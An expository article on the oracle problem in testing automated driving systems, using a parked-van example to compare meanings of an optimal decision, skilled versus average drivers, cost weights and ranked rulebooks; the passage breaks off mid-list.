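# The oracle problem for autonomous driving decisions: judging the best action when skilled and average drivers differ

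## Test oracles and why driving decisions lack one

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls. Engineers test these systems in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads. Every test needs what software engineers call a test oracle, a way to tell whether the vehicle behaved correctly. The oracle can be a rule, a program or a person.

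Some questions about driving have a simple oracle. For example, a simulator can detect a collision automatically. But suppose a delivery van is blocking half the lane, and the car waits behind it for forty seconds without incident until the van moves off. A skilled driver might have gone around at once, an average driver might have been right not to try, and there is no agreed rule for which driver the car should have matched.

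### How an ADS arrives at a path

Most automated driving systems are a chain of modules, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in order. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and satellite positioning supply raw data. Perception software uses this data to work out where the car is on a detailed map, where the lanes run, what the traffic light shows and which objects are nearby. Prediction software estimates where each moving object will go next.

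Planning then happens at three scales. Route planning picks the roads, using path-search algorithms such as Dijkstra's. Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre, such as following the vehicle ahead or changing lane, and includes the choice about the van. Motion planning sets speeds and steering angles for the next stretch, balancing safety, efficiency and comfort. A control module then converts the planned path into steering, throttle and braking commands. Some systems replace most of this chain with a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to commands, which can leave a tester with little to judge except the car's motion.

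Tang and colleagues call the planner's output the optimal trajectory. A planner's optimal trajectory is typically the one that scores best under a formula its developers wrote, so a test should also check whether that formula ranks trajectories as a good driver would.

Each test uses a scenario, which consists of a driving task, the road, and the obstacles and other road users that the car meets. The ego vehicle is the car that the system under test drives. In *Decictor*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, by setting a start and a destination, placing traffic cones and other vehicles, and running the simulation. Snapshots taken throughout a run record every vehicle's position, heading, speed and acceleration, and the ego vehicle's successive positions form its driving path. The simulator gave Apollo perfect information about its surroundings,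 so a perception error, such as a camera missing a cone, could not cause a poor path.

Industry practice is broader than this. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. Nearly all described testing software models first, then real hardware, then whole vehicles, and using simulation for rare and dangerous situations. They judge the results by collisions, success rates, human interventions and comfort, among other measures. When it was unclear whether a system had been tested enough, two of the nine relied partly on engineering experience, and none reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. The sample is small and most interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers, but companies have little reason to exaggerate their difficulty in setting these criteria.

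### What automatic checks catch

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, hosts a public competition whose rules show in detail what a machine can check. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is the percentage of it that the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ counts the infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight. Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, hitting another vehicle 0.70 and hitting a fixed object 0.60. Running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle has 0.40, running a stop sign 0.25. Some scenarios can block the road indefinitely, and a car that is still stuck after four minutes incurs another 0.40. One red light on an otherwise clean and complete route therefore gives $P = 1/1.4$, or about 71 points out of 100. Straying more than 30 metres from the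 assigned route ends the run, and so does taking no action for 180 seconds.

A program can check all of these conditions in the record of the run, but they don't determine whether the car took the best available action. If one car goes round the van after ten seconds and another waits behind it for two minutes, both can finish with 100 points.

The rule that comes closest is a penalty of up to 0.40 for driving more slowly than nearby vehicles, which CARLA applies after each quarter of the route. Because it uses the surrounding traffic as a rough standard, it should catch a car that crawls everywhere but would miss one that stays in a slow queue it could easily have left. Cheng and colleagues make the same distinction between collisions and time-outs, which have explicit criteria, and the optimality of a path, which has no clear oracle.

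### The oracle problem

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem, which predates self-driving cars, arises when no oracle exists or when the only one available takes too much effort to apply. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a class of programs as non-testable because people had "written [them] in order to determine the answer in the first place". A program that plans a car's path fits this description fairly well.

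Barr and colleagues define an oracle's possible errors by comparing it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. Write $D(a)$ for "the oracle accepts behaviour $a$" and $G(a)$ for "behaviour $a$ is right". An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, and complete if it accepts everything that is right, $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. An unsound oracle misses faults because it accepts some wrong behaviour, while an incomplete oracle raises false alarms because it rejects some right behaviour.

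A partial oracle recognises some wrong behaviour but cannot certify that behaviour is right. Collision checks are an example, because a car can drive badly for an hour without hitting anything. They can also raise false alarms. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that many test generators create situations in which the vehicle's actual brakes could not have prevented a crash, such as another car cutting in at the last moment. A collision in such a test is not evidence that the vehicle made a bad decision.

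Other partial oracles come from comparing runs. A metamorphic relation states how behaviour in two related tests should compare, and a tester can use it without knowing the right answer to either. Brown, Zhou and Chow (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing of Navigation Software*, note that the output of such software is hard or very expensive to evaluate. If a program reports a shortest route from A to B, a tester can't check it against every possible route, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, suggest swapping the start and the end instead, because the length of the shortest route should stay the same. If the program returns 12 kilometres one way and 13.5 the other, at least one answer is wrong, although the tester still doesn't know the shortest route. If it returns 13.5 both ways, the relation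 holds, but both answers may still be wrong.

The swap also works only where every road runs both ways. In a city with one-way streets, the return trip may well be longer, and a tester who forgot this would report faults in correct routes. A safer relation for a real city is that banning toll roads should never shorten the best route.

Chen and colleagues require a metamorphic relation to be a necessary property of the task, one that can be deduced. Relations about driving seldom meet that standard. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) assumed that a car should behave much the same when only the weather or lighting in a camera image changes, and they used such relations to find thousands of errors in three neural networks from a self-driving competition. The assumption seems fair for the steering angle on a given bend, but it would be wrong for speed, since a good driver slows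 down in rain. In *Validating Autonomous Driving*, Zhang (2025) therefore treats some relations as hypotheses. If one is violated, the tester may have misunderstood the system.

Testers must also decide how closely two runs have to agree. In *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022) flew simulated drones 100 metres out and 100 metres back with no obstacles, and required the two flight times to match within three seconds. One pair differed by about seven seconds because a drone was slow to register that it had reached its waypoint. They attributed the delay to computer overload and widened the tolerance to ten seconds, after which the relation never failed again. The change removed a false alarm, but a genuine seven-second fault would now also pass.

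### The case that no full oracle exists

The argument that no full oracle exists for driving decisions has four premises:

1. A complete specification would have to reproduce a driver's judgement.
2. More than one action is often acceptable.
3. Nobody observes the results of the actions that the car did not take.
4. Computing the best action is as hard as the planning task under test.

Even if all four premises were false, the several meanings of "best" would still cause problems. The premises vary considerably in strength, and each leaves room for partial oracles.

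Tian and colleagues considered it infeasible to write a specification for an autonomous car by hand because that would mean mimicking the logic of a human driver. They offered this as motivation for their method and did not argue it at length. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a specification can describe a result without describing how to reach it. For example, checking that a list is in alphabetical order takes far less work than sorting it. Similarly, a program can check whether a car obeys traffic law and keeps minimum clearances without mimicking how a human driver does so.

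The remaining question is how long to wait behind the van, or how large a gap in oncoming traffic is large enough. The answer depends on sight lines, the speed of the approaching cars and what the van's driver seems about to do, and nobody has written down conditions that cover the cases. A person can still judge recorded runs one at a time, and Barr and colleagues treat human judgement as the final source of oracle information when nothing automatic is adequate. But a person is too slow and too expensive for thousands of simulated runs, and the premise assumes that "a human driver" has one logic to mimic. If skilled and average drivers would act differently behind the van, a complete specification has to pick one of them.

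Several actions are often acceptable in a driving situation, and an oracle can allow for this by accepting a set of behaviours and rejecting the rest. The simplest kind of oracle, which compares the car's path with one expected path and reports any difference, will not work. Having several acceptable actions also makes missed faults more likely. Li and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a green light at a distance and speed that let it pass without any adjustment. When it passes, the tester cannot tell whether it was driving well or would have gone through on red too. They conclude that a test which accepts a large number of results has limited relevance, and they recommend scenarios that force the car to change its behaviour in an observable way.

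Those narrow scenarios still have a partial oracle, but its verdict is hard to extend to easier ones. A car that handles a tight merge should also handle a roomy one, a property Li and colleagues call rationality. They tested eight openly available autopilots for this property and a related one, that a car which completes a manoeuvre from one state should also complete it from every state along the way. Most of the eight fell short. A pass in a demanding scenario, where few actions are acceptable, is therefore weak evidence about ordinary scenarios, where many are.

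The premise about unobserved results is strongest on public roads, because the record of a drive contains only one path. If the car waited behind the van, nobody will know whether the oncoming driver would have slowed to let it through. In a simulator, a tester can reset the scenario, make the car go round the van and compare the outcomes. This fully answers the premise only where the rest of the scene does not respond to the car. Traffic cones, for example, stay where they are, so a comparison between passing them on the left and on the right is sound.

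Other vehicles are harder to simulate. If they follow a fixed script, they can drive into a car that took the other option, even though a human would have braked. If they react, the outcome is only as reliable as the model of their reactions. The experts whom Song and colleagues interviewed repeatedly said that the gap between simulation and reality limited their confidence, and one described critical failures that were difficult to reproduce even under identical conditions. Comparing two actions is unreliable when repeating the same action gives different results.

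The last premise, that computing the best action is as hard as the planning task itself, is Weyuker's point applied to driving. If a tester had a program that reliably found the best action, it would make sense to install it in the car. Hardness proofs for simplified versions of the planning problem give the premise some support. But the car must decide within a fraction of a second, while a tester can let a computer work on the same decision overnight. To show that a decision was poor, the tester also needs to find only one clearly better action, which may be much easier than finding the best one.

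A tester can also run a second planner written by a different team and look for disagreements. Barr and colleagues call this a pseudo-oracle and credit the idea to Davis and Weyuker. If the planners choose different paths that aren't equally good, at least one has missed the best path. Agreement is less informative, because both teams may have made the same mistake.

Route choice is an exception. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route on a fixed map quickly and exactly, without listing every route, and a separate implementation of it is as close to a full oracle as testing gets. That oracle is lost when the goal is the quickest route at half past five, because travel times depend on traffic that nobody has measured yet. Even for distance, the oracle is only as good as the map. If the map is missing a new bridge that shortens the route, both programs will return the same longer route.

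## What "the best decision" can mean

Testers usually define a poor driving decision by comparing it with the best one. *Evaluating Decision Optimality of Autonomous Driving via Metamorphic Testing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the *Decictor* paper, defines a non-optimal decision as one that completes the driving task safely but doesn't follow the optimal path $\tau^*(s)$ for scenario $s$. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies the same approach to AI systems that act in a physical or simulated space, and defines the unknown best plan as the one with the lowest cost, $\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta'} C(\theta')$.

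The formula does not specify what counts as a cost, whose risk of crashing to use, or whether it can use facts that emerged only later. "Best" can therefore mean the choice with the lowest expected cost given what the driver knew, the choice that turned out to have the lowest cost, a choice that no alternative beats on every criterion, any choice that is good enough, or the best choice for a driver of a given ability. Cheng and colleagues accept that different people may call the same decision optimal or non-optimal, and some of that disagreement probably comes from people meaning different things by "best".

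### A parked van in numbers

Take an invented example, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic. A van has parked in the car's lane, and another car is coming the other way. A driver who waits for it to pass loses 12 seconds and takes no risk. A driver who goes now loses no time but has a collision with probability $p$. The cost of either choice, in seconds, is

$$C = \text{delay} + w\,p$$

where $w$ is the delay that would be as bad as one collision. Let $w$ be 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days. A skilled driver has $p = 0.000001$, so going costs 5 and beats waiting, which costs 12. An average driver has $p = 0.000004$, so going costs 20 and waiting is better.

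| Driver | Collision probability | Cost of waiting | Cost of going, $w$ = 5,000,000 | Cost of going, $w$ = 20,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.000001 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| Average | 0.000004 | 12 | 20 | 80 |

If a collision counts for 20,000,000 seconds, the skilled driver should wait too. Going is better when $p < 12/w$, so the average driver should go only if $w$ is below 3,000,000, and the skilled driver only if it is below 12,000,000. The drivers should act differently only when $w$ is between those two values. Otherwise, it makes no difference which of them serves as the standard.

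Real testers would struggle to get these numbers, because they would need about 750,000 passes without a collision to show with 95% confidence that a driver's $p$ is below 0.000004.

### What the driver knew and what happened next

The choice with the lowest expected cost is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[\,C(a, Y) \mid x\,]$$

where $x$ is everything the driver knew when deciding and $Y$ is what the other road users went on to do. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent that always chooses this way perfectly rational. They stress that it doesn't have to be omniscient, because the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs.

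*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) points out that rare disasters can dominate an expected cost. The average driver's expected cost of going comes entirely from an event that happens once in 250,000 passes. If the true probability were half as large, that expected cost would be 10 and going would become the better decision, although nobody watching the driver could notice the difference.

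Wang and Dobriban also work out what to do when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose a system has only a prediction set, which is a list of outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For an action whose worst loss is $\ell^{\text{in}}$ on the list and $\ell^{\text{out}}$ off it, the highest possible expected loss is

$$\ell^{\text{in}} + \alpha\,(\ell^{\text{out}} - \ell^{\text{in}})_+$$

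where the subscript means that a negative difference counts as zero. They recommend the action for which this figure is lowest.

In the van example, suppose an ADS is 95% sure that the oncoming car will hold its lane and speed, in which case going is safe. Then $\ell^{\text{in}}$ is 0, $\ell^{\text{out}}$ is 5,000,000, and the figure for going is 250,000, against 12 for waiting. The ADS should wait unless its guarantee is better than about 99.9998%. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) criticises control methods that plan for the worst case as excessively cautious, because worst cases are rare on real roads. That criticism is fair if the system could have estimated the probabilities, but a system with nothing better than the 95% guarantee would be right to wait.

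The lowest-cost choice in hindsight replaces the expectation with what actually happened, $\arg\min_a C(a, y)$. Suppose the average driver waits, and the oncoming car then turns into a side street before it reaches the van. Going would have had zero cost, so the 12 seconds were wasted. Waiting was still the right decision, because at the time it had a cost of 12 and going had an expected cost of 20. If the oncoming car had been indicating and the driver had overlooked the signal, a critic could say without hindsight that $p$ was lower than the driver assumed.

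A policy can be bad even if nearly every decision made under it looks right in hindsight. If the average driver meets 250,000 such vans and always goes, the expected result is one collision and 249,999 passes that each seem right because they saved time. Going saves 3,000,000 seconds in total, but the collision counts as a loss of 5,000,000 seconds.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles and told them how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though they said that outcomes should not affect their judgement.

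The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, and each rated the same decision with different outcomes. Some gave matching ratings because they remembered their earlier answer, which could have hidden part of the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, none of whom rated the same decision more than once, and found the bias again. None of these decisions involved driving, but there is no obvious reason why someone watching a recorded near miss would be immune. Stopping the recording at the moment of decision would remove the temptation to judge the decision by its outcome.

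Outcomes are still evidence about $p$. If a tester is unsure whether a driver's collision probability is 0.000001 or 0.000004, one collision multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by four, which is a good reason to re-examine the estimate behind the decision. One safe pass lowers those odds by only about three parts in a million.

### Unbeaten choices and good-enough choices

Unlike the two meanings so far, Pareto optimality does not require a value for $w$. Let $c_1(a), \dots, c_k(a)$ be the separate costs of choice $a$, such as delay and risk. Choice $a$ is Pareto optimal if no alternative $b$ has $c_i(b) \le c_i(a)$ for every $i$ and $c_i(b) < c_i(a)$ for at least one $i$.

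At the van, waiting loses 12 seconds but carries no risk, while going loses no time but carries some risk. Neither option is better on both counts, so both are Pareto optimal for every driver and every value of $w$. In their survey of interactive driving, Tian and colleagues describe a similar choice at a two-lane roundabout. A car heading for one of the exits can stay in the outer lane, which is generally safer, or take the inner lane, which is shorter but exposes it to vehicles coming up from behind. A tester who relies on Pareto optimality cannot call either choice wrong.

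If the road clears after 12 seconds and the car stays behind the van for 40, the tester can fault it. Leaving at 12 seconds would have been quicker and no riskier, so waiting is the worse choice whatever a collision is worth. Such faults are the easiest to defend, because even people who disagree about $w$ should accept them.

A choice can also be Pareto optimal even if no value of $w$ makes it the one with the lowest total of delay plus $w$ times risk. Suppose the average driver can edge out slowly, which takes 8 seconds and has a collision probability of 0.000002. Edging out is safer than going at once and quicker than waiting, so neither alternative beats it on both counts. But it has a lower total than waiting only if $w$ is below 2,000,000, and a lower total than going at once only if $w$ is above 4,000,000. No value satisfies both conditions, so a driver who is minimising the total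 should never edge out.

A choice $a$ is good enough if its cost $C(a)$ is at or below a limit $L$. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon. As Russell and Subramanian describe it, Simon studied designs that deliberate until they find a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". He did so because real decision makers have limited time and limited ability to deliberate, which is also true of a car's computer.

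With $L = 15$ and $w = 5{,}000{,}000$, the skilled driver may go, at a cost of 5, or wait, at a cost of 12, so waiting is non-optimal but good enough. The average driver may wait but not go, because going has a cost of 20. This meaning suits testing because it allows several acceptable actions and tolerates a loss of a few seconds. Its weakness is that someone has to choose $L$. At $L = 25$ the average driver may go as well, and a tester free to move the limit could pass or fail almost any decision. The limit also doesn't measure how much better the best option was, a gap that decision theorists call regret.

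### The best choice for a driver of given ability

For a driver of ability $k$, the best choice is

$$a_k^* = \arg\min_a \big[\text{delay}(a) + w\,p_k(a)\big]$$

where $p_k(a)$ is the true collision probability when that driver takes action $a$. This differs from the lowest expected cost when drivers misjudge themselves. Suppose the average driver believes that they are as good as the skilled one. On that belief, going costs 5 and is the best choice. With the driver's real ability it costs 20, and waiting is the best choice. A tester who wants to fault the decision to go therefore has to say whether the driver is answerable for the mistaken belief.

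A driver's ability is also hard to judge from ordinary driving. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that critical situations tend to bring out people's peak performance, while routine ones bring out typical performance. A skilled driver going round a van on the way home may be using only part of that skill. A value of $p$ measured in an emergency braking experiment on a test track could therefore overstate how well someone drives in routine traffic.

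Russell and Subramanian offer a version of this meaning for computer programs, which they call bounded optimality. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that it can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ the average value of the results when it runs program $l$ in a set of situations $\mathbf{E}$. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

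They contrast this with perfect rationality, which no real program achieves outside trivial settings because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that always finds the right move but runs out of time still loses.

### Why drivers disagree

Two drivers who meet the same van can rightly make different choices for three reasons. They may differ in ability, which changes $p$ through their reactions and control of the car. They may differ in preference, which changes $w$. They may also differ in information, which changes what they can reasonably believe about $p$.

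The record of a drive usually doesn't show which reason the driver had. An average driver with $w = 5{,}000{,}000$ waits at the van because they can't pass it safely enough. A skilled driver with $w = 20{,}000{,}000$ could make the pass but also waits, because they care more about avoiding collisions. An ADS that copies the average driver's behaviour but has quicker reactions will wait too, even though it may have no reason to.

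Preferences can be badly wrong without anyone having chosen them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, studied reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. They compared three drives: one that reaches the destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. If $G$ is the score of a drive and $q$ is the chance of success, the formula is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

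$$G(\text{parked}) = q\,G(\text{success}) + (1-q)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $q$ gives the crash risk that the formula allows. The same calculation at the van gives $1 - q = 12/w$.

Of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could analyse, seven ranked the drive that crashed above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as a rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. All nine came from research projects, and one was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. But eight teams explained how they had designed their formulas, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the system drove satisfactorily. The values of $w$ in these projects were side effects of getting the training to work, not anyone's considered view of risk.

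Drivers can have different information because they sit in different positions or because one understands the scene better. Someone in a high cab may see past the van to an empty road, while someone in a low car sees only its rear doors. *Human-like Decision-Making System for Overtaking Stationary Vehicles Based on Traffic Scene Interpretation* (2021) describes two opposite failures of scene understanding in earlier methods for passing stopped vehicles. Methods that treat the manoeuvre as an optional lane change tend to overtake when they shouldn't, for example past a queue. Methods that first try to determine whether a vehicle is parked get stuck behind any vehicle they can't classify.

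Ability and information overlap. *Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Bin Firoz, 2025) gives the example of skilled drivers who anticipate a pedestrian hidden behind a stopped bus. These drivers have the same view as everyone else but infer more from it. Part of what people call driving skill is therefore better information, which faster brakes would not replace.

An experiment in the CARLA simulator shows that information can matter a great deal. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied a common training method in which a neural network with cameras and lidar learns to copy an expert program. The expert reads the positions and speeds of all vehicles directly from the simulator, including vehicles the network cannot see. Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert so that it ignored road users outside the network's camera view, drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and left more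 room for oncoming cars when turning across their path.

These changes did not raise the expert's own score, but they did raise the score of the network that copied it. With the same network design and amount of training data, the network's average driving score rose from 22.51 to 34.05 out of 100 on 36 routes of about two kilometres each. On 220 much shorter routes, where its score was already far higher, it gained only about 1.4 points.

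The original expert's actions may have been too risky for a driver with less information. The expert could pass close to other cars because it knew exactly what they were doing. Or the network may have been unable to learn when to brake for things it never saw. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the better-informed driver was a poor example for the less-informed one.

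### What an ADS should inherit

An ADS has the least reason to inherit human ability, because it has its own reaction time, brakes and control software, and therefore its own $p$. A system with $p = 0.0000005$ at the van should go even with $w = 20{,}000{,}000$, when both human drivers should wait, because its expected loss from going is 10. A system with $p = 0.00001$ has an expected loss of 50 from going at the lower value of $w$, so it should wait where the skilled human should go.

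Judging each system by its own ability creates a loophole. The second system could wait behind every van and never make a non-optimal decision, because waiting really is its best option. A test of its decisions would miss that it drives poorly, so a separate minimum standard of ability is needed. Wang and colleagues usefully separate the two terms in "careful and competent driver", taking "careful" to mean recognising risk in time and "competent" to mean excellent driving capability. They also warn that a driver who is too careful undermines mobility. An incompetent system may need to be slow to be safe, but this is a reason to improve it or keep it off the road.

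Judging a decision also requires considering what information the ADS could have had. It would be unfair to fault an ADS for failing to use something its sensors could not have detected. But the manufacturer chooses the sensors, and leaving out a side camera should not excuse every mistake on that side. The car can also act to get more information, for instance by moving slightly towards the centre of the lane to look past the van. A driver who could have got a better view by taking an extra half a second has a weaker excuse for not knowing what was there.

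An ADS should take only its preferences from people, and not necessarily from drivers. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function, which ranks possible results, as external to the agent and as defining the problem the designer has to solve. Knox and colleagues likewise hold that the true reward function belongs to the task and should not change with the skill of the system being trained. On this view, a skilled driver's $p$ can justify going when an average driver should wait, but skill does not entitle anyone to set the utility of a collision.

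Knox and colleagues list the people with a stake in that value, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, manufacturers and regulators. In the van example, the oncoming driver bears much of the risk and gains none of the 12 seconds. A value of $w$ inferred from impatient drivers' behavior would probably give that person too little weight. The right value may also vary by place and journey, since Knox and colleagues expect priorities to differ between regions and between vehicles. Some designers avoid choosing a value by putting safety strictly before speed, but a car that followed this rule literally would wait whenever going carried any extra risk.

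### Whether an ADS needs a human standard

If an ADS has its own ability and information, and society supplies $w$, it has its own optimum. One could then argue that a human reference driver is unnecessary and even harmful, because it would hold a better machine to human limits. Bounded optimality supports this argument, since it is defined in terms of a machine, its programs and its surroundings, with no human driver.

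Russell and Subramanian also show that such an optimum can be worked out for simple tasks in which a machine chooses among decision procedures, where procedure $i$ takes time $t_i$ and gives a result of quality $q_i$. If each unit of time reduces the result's value by $c$, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$. If there is a fixed deadline instead, it runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Their main example is a machine that sorts mail, where each letter is a separate problem. Driving is much harder, because a decision at one van affects where the car will be at the next junction.

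The argument succeeds as a point about definitions, but it is less helpful to a tester who has a recording of one decision, because bounded optimality applies to whole programs. The best program that fits on a car's computer may handle some scenes badly to handle more common or more dangerous ones well. A manufacturer could therefore excuse any single poor decision as a tradeoff for good ones elsewhere. The excuse weakens if the same poor decision keeps recurring in ordinary traffic, since common situations count heavily in $V$.

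A tester also needs values for $p$, which nobody can supply directly. Human driving can provide evidence for them, even if it doesn't define the right decision. If thousands of careful drivers go round vans in a certain situation and very few of them crash, a system with at least their ability and information can probably do the same.

Finally, the system's own $p$ depends on the people around it. An oncoming driver expects the car beside the van to behave roughly as a human would. An ADS with excellent brakes might calculate that it can fit through a gap no human would try, and be right about its own movements. But if pulling out makes the oncoming driver swerve, the risk from that swerve belongs in the cost of going.

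## Safety against efficiency: when caution is an error

When a car waits out of caution, a tester can see the delay in its log but not any collision that the wait prevented.

Watching more runs helps little because these collisions, like those at the parked van, are so rare. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes this argument about fatal accidents, which human drivers have about once in a million hours. An ADS would have to drive more than 30 million miles to show that it matches them, and any change to its planning software would restart the count. All three authors worked at Mobileye, which had its own alternative to mileage testing to promote, but the arithmetic still holds.

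Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for harmless roadside objects that could make a self-driving car stop, but they also had no oracle for judging whether a decision was too conservative. They suspected that companies make their planners as cautious as possible, because one fatal crash can badly damage a company.

### A cyclist and a double yellow line

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 experts, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, how automated cars should handle routine situations with no clearly best action. Each expert worked through an online questionnaire while a researcher listened. The researchers coded the answers independently, settled disagreements by discussion and identified 13 categories of reasons, including safety, traffic law,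 efficiency, comfort and fairness.

One expert said that putting zero risk first could result in no movement at all. This is hard to dispute, since almost any trip is riskier than staying parked, and anyone who approves of driving accepts some risk to get somewhere. Another expert warned that needless stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic. According to the interviews, staying behind a vehicle may also carry little risk at first but more the longer the car hesitates.

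The experts then watched a video in which an automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The one expert with a legal background was the only one who explicitly said the car should stay behind. Several others thought it should overtake, even across the lines, because following could frustrate other drivers, stress the cyclist and create risks of its own.

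This is not a vote of 17 to 1, because the questions asked what the car would do, and the experts who said what it should do were volunteering an opinion. The researchers also found their experts through their own networks and referrals. The experts' reasons are more useful than the count. Experts on both sides cited safety. One wanted the car to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another wanted it to avoid disrupting traffic, so agreeing that safety comes first did not settle what the car should do.

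Suryana and colleagues recommend that a car should always prioritise safety and may bend a traffic rule for comfort or efficiency if safety is "fully maintained". Taken literally, this recommendation brings back the problem of zero risk, so it needs a way to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The questionnaire then described three possible actions. Staying behind the cyclist neglects the passenger's interests, passing within the lane neglects the cyclist's, and passing in the opposite lane disregards the road rules. The following numbers are invented. "Missing clearance" is how far the car falls short of a comfortable distance from the cyclist.

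| Action | Delay | Missing clearance | Time over the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 40 s | 0 | 0 |
| Pass within the lane | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 |
| Cross the lines | 0 | 0 | 6 s |

All three actions are Pareto optimal, so a tester needs some further principle to choose between them.

### Adding up the costs

A weighted sum turns every cost into the same unit. Let $d$ be the delay in seconds, $m$ the missing clearance in metres and $t$ the seconds spent over the lines. The total is

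$$C = d + k\,m + \ell\,t$$

where the weights $k$ and $\ell$ state how many seconds of delay are as bad as one missing metre or one second over the lines.

| $k$ | $\ell$ | Stay behind | Pass within the lane | Cross the lines | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 40 | 70 | 30 | Cross the lines |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 60 | Stay behind |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 35 | 60 | Pass within the lane |

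All of these weights are plausible, but each row has a different winner, so a tester should set the weights before seeing how the car drove.

The weights also contain an implicit estimate of risk. The value of $k$ depends on how much more likely a collision becomes with each missing metre, and on how bad a collision would be. Two testers who agree on how bad it would be could still choose different values because they disagree on how likely it is.

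Another difficulty is that a long enough delay can justify passing the cyclist at any distance, however small. With $k = 100$, passing within the lane carries a penalty equivalent to 70 seconds of waiting. If oncoming traffic prevents the car from crossing the lines, squeezing past becomes the better choice once the expected wait exceeds 70 seconds. Accepting more risk for a larger benefit is reasonable, but here the passenger gets the benefit and the cyclist bears most of the risk.

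Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, showed this sensitivity in a planner at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. The car had to change lanes before a junction, but a stationary vehicle kept it from doing so early enough. The planner scored each path by adding two penalties, one for changing lanes close to the junction and a weighted one for turning. When the researchers raised the turning weight from zero to a positive value, the best path changed.

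### Ranking the rules

Censi and colleagues mainly propose ranking rules by priority, which removes the need for most weights. In their system, a rule is a function $r$ that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules together with a ranking, which may be incomplete. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

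In other words, $x$ may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

If the ranking is complete, the car compares actions by the most important rule and uses lower rules only to break ties. In the cyclist example, staying behind is best if clearance ranks first, the lines second and delay third. Crossing the lines is best if delay ranks above them. Whatever the order, a large gain on a lower rule can't make up for a small loss on a higher one. With clearance first, the car can't pass even one centimetre too close to the cyclist to avoid an hour's delay.

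Censi and colleagues soften this by penalising clearance only when it falls below a threshold $C_0$:

$$\kappa(x) = \max(0,\; C_0 - l_x)$$

where $l_x$ is the smallest sideways distance between the path and the obstacle. Room beyond $C_0$ earns nothing, so lower rules can decide between paths that all leave enough space. The strictness of the rulebook then depends heavily on $C_0$, which the researchers suggest could be learned from data on local driving.

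An incomplete ranking can leave several best actions. Censi and colleagues give an example with an obstacle in the lane and four possible paths:

- path $a$ is blocked by the obstacle;
- path $b$ stays in the lane but passes too close;
- path $c$ crosses the lane boundary and leaves enough room;
- path $d$ does the same as $c$ but is longer.

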